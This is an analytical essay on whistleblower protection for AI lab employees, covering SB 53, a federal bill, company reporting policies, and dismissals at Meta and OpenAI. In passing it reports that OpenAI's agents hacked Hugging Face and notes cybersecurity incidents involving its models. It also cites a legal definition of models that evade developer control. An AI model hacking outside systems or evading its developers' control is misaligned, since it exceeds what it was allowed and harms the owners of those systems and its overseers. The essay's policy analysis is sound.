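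One objection to the fourth premise is that insiders may misjudge risk. An engineer on one team may not know about a safeguard that another team has built, and capable researchers disagree about how dangerous current models are. AIWI cites a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers study in which whistleblowers detected 43% of the fraud at private corporations and professional auditors detected 19%. The study is good evidence that insiders notice fraud, but fraud has usually already happened and leaves records. A warning that a model might become uncontrollable is a forecast, which is much harder to check.

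Whistleblower Aid's procedure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A lawyer and then an agency see the evidence before the public does, so a mistaken report may do no more than waste some investigators' time. However, lawyers are trained to judge whether a claim is legally sound, not whether a model is dangerous. Outside experts would help most here, but there is little information about whether Whistleblower Aid uses them.

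The other objection is that disclosures may expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have argued this when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information. This is a reasonable worry when an employee publishes documents, since details of how a lab trains its models could help competitors. The objection is much weaker for a confidential report to an agency, and Encode recommends reporting through an agency or a lawyer partly to avoid breaking trade secret law. Most safety reports also don't need to include the most valuable secrets. For example, an employee can show that a lab skipped a test without handing over the model or explaining how the lab built it. Reporting is harder when the proof is itself sensitive, such as a transcript of a model explaining how to carry out an attack.

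### Reporting inside the company

Employees can also use their lab's own reporting system. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its reporting policy. The three-page policy included an anonymous channel, but the company's legal team largely ran the system. That is a conflict of interest, because the same team would defend OpenAI if an employee later sued.

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy. The campaign asked companies to publish their policies first, and then results such as how many reports they receive and how many people leave after making one. The second request is more useful,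 because a company can write a good policy and ignore it. One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company to Transformer.

Whistleblower Aid did not sign AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* at its launch. The 24 organisations and 11 individuals listed as signatories include the Government Accountability Project, LASST, Psst.org, The Signals Network, WHISPeR and Whistleblower Partners LLP, a separate law firm with a similar name. AIWI said it might announce more signatories later, but there is no sign that Whistleblower Aid joined them. It is also not known whether anyone asked Whistleblower Aid to sign, so its absence is weak evidence of its view of the campaign.

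Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, covering failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it promises to take as its models become more capable. OpenAI then replaced its three pages with thirteen. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the main changes:

| | OpenAI's 2024 policy | OpenAI's 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
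| AI safety | Unclear which concerns led to an independent investigation | A separate category, with examples such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing |
| Who coordinates | The legal team | A compliance team, whose independence is still unclear |
| Replies | At the company's discretion | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days |
| Retaliation | A promise not to retaliate | The same promise, plus a check 30 to 45 days after a retaliation case closes |

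AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. AIWI had discussed them with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. OpenAI still had no appeal process and had made no commitment to publish results. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies.

These policies cover some concerns that Whistleblower Aid might not. The third employee, for example, suspects no law-breaking but could report under OpenAI's safety category. But a promise in a company policy would protect that employee much less than a legal right would. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that standard contract terms may override the policy.

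Many staff seem to sense this. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, one anonymous insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the reporting system. We can't tell from a few anonymous comments how common such fears are, but a reporting system won't work well if employees are afraid to be seen learning about it.

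The danger of internal reporting is harder to judge. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others on corporate retaliation cases brought under federal law, in which more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. But about three quarters of the people who received SEC awards had also raised their concerns internally first. If most whistleblowers start inside the company, most retaliation cases will involve people who did so, even if internal reporting is no riskier than going to an agency.

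Internal reports can also work faster. A manager can delay a launch the same day, while an SEC investigation can take years. For a minor problem, telling a manager is usually sensible. For a serious one, AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating it, which fits Whistleblower Aid's advice. The lawyer can check whether the employee should report to an agency first, or at the same time, so that the law already protects them when the company finds out.

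## Late 2025 and 2026: new legal protection, and dismissals at Meta and OpenAI

Before 2026, American law gave AI lab employees little protection if they reported dangers that were not illegal. California's SB 53 has partly closed that gap, and a federal bill would close more of it if passed. But in 2026 Meta dismissed two Whistleblower Aid clients who had given evidence to Congress, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with outsiders.

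### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about such risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

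These duties matter to whistleblowers because California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of law-breaking, and few safety laws used to apply to labs. The statute now protects any employee of a large lab, even one with no safety role, who reports that the lab ignored its own framework. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation happened.

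SB 53 also protects some reports where nobody has broken the law, but only from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

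- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Bullock and Arnold's example of a lab whose model can plan devastating cyberattacks would probably not qualify, because the attacks they imagine would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, well short of $1 billion, and a human user would direct them. An employee might still be able to report that the lab misrepresented its test results, but only if the false statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it, or the lab's framework for managing it.

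Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief its board every quarter on reports and its responses, so managers can't quietly ignore a complaint. However, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim if the company punished them.

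### Criticism of the law

The most common complaint is that SB 53 covers too few people. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and all employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees in safety roles. Labs often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find it. It is also unclear which employees are covered. A court could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

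Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that companies feared exposure of their trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. The worry about trade secrets is weaker because the new law protects reports made outside the company only if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk in advance, and any employee can report that a company has broken its framework, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far in presenting the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. The main difficulty is the threshold for catastrophic risk. As LawAI points out, it is very hard to estimate how many people a new technology might kill, and an employee who expected 49 deaths would seem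 to fall short.

Penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer. Critics and supporters disagree about what the employee can recover. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), written by two lawyers at Katz Banks Kumin, criticises SB 53 for not explicitly authorising compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. LawAI says that an employee who sues would be entitled to damages and a court order. Both may be right, since courts can award damages that a statute doesn't spell out.

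Many employees can't easily tell whether the law covers their employer. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. The list has probably grown since then, but which labs belong on it depends on computing figures that they don't always publish. The federal government may also challenge the law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws.

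### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would apply nationwide and protect people who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

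This threshold is much lower than SB 53's. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that courts haven't required them to show a looming catastrophe. The bill would also give employees who win a retaliation case their jobs back, along with back pay, damages and legal fees. Employers couldn't use a contract to take these rights away, so exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024 couldn't block a protected report.

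Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill would protect reports to the government or inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. They also expect it to exclude fears about highly speculative future harms, which may include many safety researchers' concerns about models that don't exist yet.

There is no sign that the bill has become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because of the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports. The amendment's status since then is unclear. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the whistleblower bill in mid-October. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends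 in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Whistleblower Aid doesn't appear to be among the bill's public backers. In 2025, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling it. The list published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office includes the Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Signals Network and Encode, but not Whistleblower Aid. Its absence doesn't suggest that it opposes the bill, since it is a small law office that mostly works on individual cases and may not have been asked.

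### Example: a skipped safety test

Suppose an engineer at a large lab in California learns that the lab released a model without running a safety test it had promised in its published framework. She doesn't work on safety. She wants to tell the state attorney general and keep her job.

In 2024 she would probably have had no protection. The framework was voluntary, so the lab did not necessarily break the law by skipping the test. A lawyer could have looked for another violation for her to report, such as a false statement to investors or customers about testing. Without one, the general statute would not have covered her.

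Her position is much better under SB 53. A large developer must follow its framework, so skipping the test is itself a violation, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe it happened. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous or that she is a covered employee. But she would lose this protection if she were a contractor or told a newspaper instead.

The federal bill might help her less than SB 53 does. A missed test isn't necessarily a substantial and specific danger, and the lab's framework is not a federal law. She would have a stronger case if she also knew that an earlier version of the model had given useful instructions for making a pathogen, and that managers had released the new version without checking whether it did too.

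If the lab had never promised the test, the federal bill would treat her in much the same way, because its protection depends on the danger rather than the promise. But she would lose her main argument under SB 53. To be protected, she would have to be a covered employee and reasonably believe that the missing test created a danger from a catastrophic risk.

| Is her report to the attorney general protected? | The lab promised the test | The lab made no such promise |
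|---|---|---|
| **2024** | Probably not, unless the promise misled investors or customers | Almost certainly not |
| **SB 53** | Yes | Only if she has a safety role and the risk is catastrophic |
| **Federal bill, if passed** | Only if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger | The same |

SB 53 therefore gives labs some reason to promise less. A large developer must publish a framework, but if the framework is vague, employees will find it harder to show that the company broke it.

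### The Meta virtual reality disclosure

In September 2025, Whistleblower Aid publicised a disclosure by six current and former Meta researchers. The disclosure was about child safety in virtual reality (VR) and other consumer products, not frontier AI models, but it is the best-documented recent example of Whistleblower Aid representing current employees of a large technology company.

The researchers alleged that Meta had deleted or altered internal research showing that children, some aged 10 or younger, had experienced grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its products. According to Whistleblower Aid (2025), after one researcher objected to instructions to avoid research that might produce evidence of harm, a manager told them to "swallow that ick". The researchers also described an internal effort, Project Salsa, to lower the minimum age for Meta's VR platforms from 13 to 10. Meta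 denied the allegations, saying the researchers had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative.

The disclosure went to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. Like Frances Haugen, the six whistleblowers alleged that executives had misled shareholders. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. The other four stayed anonymous.

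Two of those four, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, still worked at Meta. The company told DeFriez on 13 January 2026 that he was losing his job, and dismissed Sevedge on 20 May. On 1 July, Whistleblower Aid and Katz Banks Kumin wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Meta had retaliated against both. Whistleblower Aid represented the men in their whistleblowing, and Katz Banks Kumin in the employment dispute. According to the lawyers, Meta had told DeFriez that it was eliminating his role in a reorganisation. Grassley (2026) attached the letter to his questions to Meta, one of which was whether it had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress. He asked for answers by early August, but no public reply from Meta has been found.

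The lawyers' evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They say that both men had excellent performance reviews and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time. Meta had also tried to identify the anonymous whistleblowers during a New Mexico lawsuit over child safety. It asked Sattizahn who they were in November 2025, and a court upheld his refusal to answer. It tried again when it cross-examined him in February 2026, after it had told DeFriez that he was losing his job. Meta may have been trying to confirm what it already suspected, but the questions could also mean that it didn't know DeFriez was one of them when it decided to dismiss him.

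Meta could have found out in several ways. The committee published the men's declarations, which described their roles and the concerns they had raised internally. *The Washington Post* quoted a message sent to DeFriez personally, and its reporters showed Meta the original when they asked for comment. Meta also logged which employees opened which files, and at least one document given to the committee carried a watermark that could identify whoever had accessed it. DeFriez had also drawn attention to himself by sharing the *Post*'s article on Meta's internal platform.

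Whistleblower Aid could keep its clients' names off the disclosure, but it couldn't control what the committee or journalists published, or erase Meta's logs. An AI lab employee would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because only a few people may have seen the results of a particular safety test. A lawyer can suggest describing a document instead of handing it over, though this makes the report less convincing.

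The two men may be able to sue under the Dodd-Frank Act because they reported to the SEC before they lost their jobs. Because Meta is publicly traded, they may also have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report securities fraud. Even if they win, they will have gone months or years without their old salaries, and Whistleblower Aid doesn't pay its clients' living expenses.

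### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that part of the investigation concerned information about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

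The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, writing that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Koch and colleagues summarise their individual accounts:

- **Wang** said that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.
- **Korbak** had been a point of contact for independent evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.
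- **Balesni** said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni's account doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if he is right about what he was told, OpenAI might have objected to the confidential details it thought he was sharing, not to his views on safety. OpenAI hasn't published evidence for its version either.

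No public account names the researchers' lawyers, and nothing connects them to Whistleblower Aid.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no answer from OpenAI has become public.

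The lawmakers' description of the three researchers as apparent whistleblowers may not help them in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The federal bill wouldn't change this. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI really dismissed them for raising concerns internally about a violation of law or a catastrophic risk. If they showed that raising such concerns contributed to their dismissal, California law would require OpenAI to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

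It can be hard for outsiders to judge whether a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated to her dismissal. She denied the discrimination allegation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

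A lawyer could have warned the three researchers that the law doesn't protect conversations with outside safety groups. But they say they were doing their jobs, so they may have seen no reason to consult one. Whistleblower Aid's advice to speak to a lawyer first works best for people who already think of themselves as potential whistleblowers. Safety researchers who regularly talk to outside evaluators may need advice earlier, and written permission from their employer that says what they can share.

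An employer may also read ordinary security precautions as an attempt to hide a leak. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them, and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for privacy.

The choice of recipient may matter more than the precautions. In the week the dismissals became public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. California law would protect an employee who reasonably believed that OpenAI had illegally failed to report such an incident and took the evidence to Bonta's office. The same employee would probably have no protection if they sent the evidence to a safety nonprofit, even if the nonprofit's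 researchers understood it better.
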